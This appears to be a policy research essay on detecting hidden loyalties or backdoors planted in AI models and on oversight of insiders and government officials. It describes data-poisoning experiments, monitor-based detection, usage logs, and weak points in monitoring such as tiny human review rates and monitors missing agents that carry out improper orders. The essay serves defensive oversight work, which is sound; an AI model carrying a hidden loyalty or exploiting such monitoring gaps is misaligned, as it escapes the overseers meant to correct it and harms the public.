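A hidden loyalty is a property of a model, so testers need to examine the model and how the company made it. White-box access might show whether the model treats one person differently from similar people. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that such treatment may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge about a famous person. Lamerton and Roger did not try white-box methods on their models, but they cite earlier research in which simple measurements of internal activity detected models with backdoors.

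They did check the training data, with more success. In one experiment, about one in eight training conversations was bad. A separate AI model rated 100 random conversations for how worrying they looked. It gave seven the top rating, and five of those were bad. A sample of that size would contain about 12 bad conversations, so the check missed more than half, but finding one would be enough to start an investigation.

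The false alarms are more of a problem. Two harmless conversations in 100 also got the top rating, and at that rate a check of a million would produce 20,000 false alarms. The sample is tiny, so the true rate could be quite different. Still, governments don't seem to get this kind of evidence now, and the check found something without being given the politician's name.

Banerjee suggests another check that needs no access to training. A government could have models from several companies review one another's work, since one person is unlikely to have corrupted all of them. This seems worth doing, but Banerjee thinks one company will probably pull far ahead, and then nobody could check its best model.

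None of this would reveal an executive who gives improper orders to an ordinary model. Officials would detect that only with records about the people who have access. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies tell regulators, in confidence, how many people have each level of access, how the company monitors and logs their use, and how it vets them. A usage log could also show who ran which version, when, with which safeguards off, and how much computing power they used. If someone outside the testing teams used a helpful-only model heavily for a month without explanation, that would at least justify a question, though there could be an innocent reason.

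*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) identifies misuse by insiders as a concern but finds no standard procedure for reporting on internal models.

Logs are only useful if someone reads them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Automated monitors flag about 100,000, and people review about 50, or one in every one to two million transcripts. A monitor designed to catch misbehaving AI might not flag an agent that faithfully carries out an executive's improper request.

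Banerjee suggests concentrating on what people ask for. Agents may take thousands of actions after one instruction, so people's instructions are much quicker to check than agents' actions, and much easier to understand. Companies could also test whether their reviewers notice suspicious requests by having an authorised tester send some from a staff account. Pistillo and colleagues propose a similar test, planting flaws in AI agents' work, much as American airport security adds fake weapons to screeners' X-ray images.

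An insider with enough authority might tamper with any of these records, so an outside body should hold a copy. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* also recommends that controls on the training systems apply to executives, who in many companies would be the easiest people to exempt.

### When officials are the danger

Deeper access would give a government more evidence about insiders, but also more power. Banerjee's list of principals includes senior officials in the United States and allied countries. Someone who receives a model without safeguards in order to test it could also use it against political opponents, or help another person do so.

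Some of the conditions for misuse by government officials already exist. Officials often get models with reduced safeguards, and because of the secrecy around testing, they may have a powerful model before the public knows it exists. It is conjecture that any official would abuse such a model, just as it is for company executives, and no public evidence suggests that an official has.

How much an official could do depends on where the model runs. A tester who uses a capped API for a few days can do far less than an executive who can direct thousands of agents, and the company can cut off the tester's access. If the government holds the weights on its own machines, as it might for classified tests, the company may be unable to see how officials use the model or to stop them.

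Even access through an API may leave no useful record of misuse, because government testers might use one that doesn't store their questions and answers, as Anthropic's outside evaluators do. One solution is to keep the content secret but record which official used which version, when and how much, and to give that record to someone outside the agency, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee.

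Usage logs from companies need similar limits. They could reveal what a company's researchers are working on and which of them disagree with the government. An official could use that information to put pressure on the company, so regulators should probably receive access counts and summaries routinely but need a court's permission to read what a named employee wrote.
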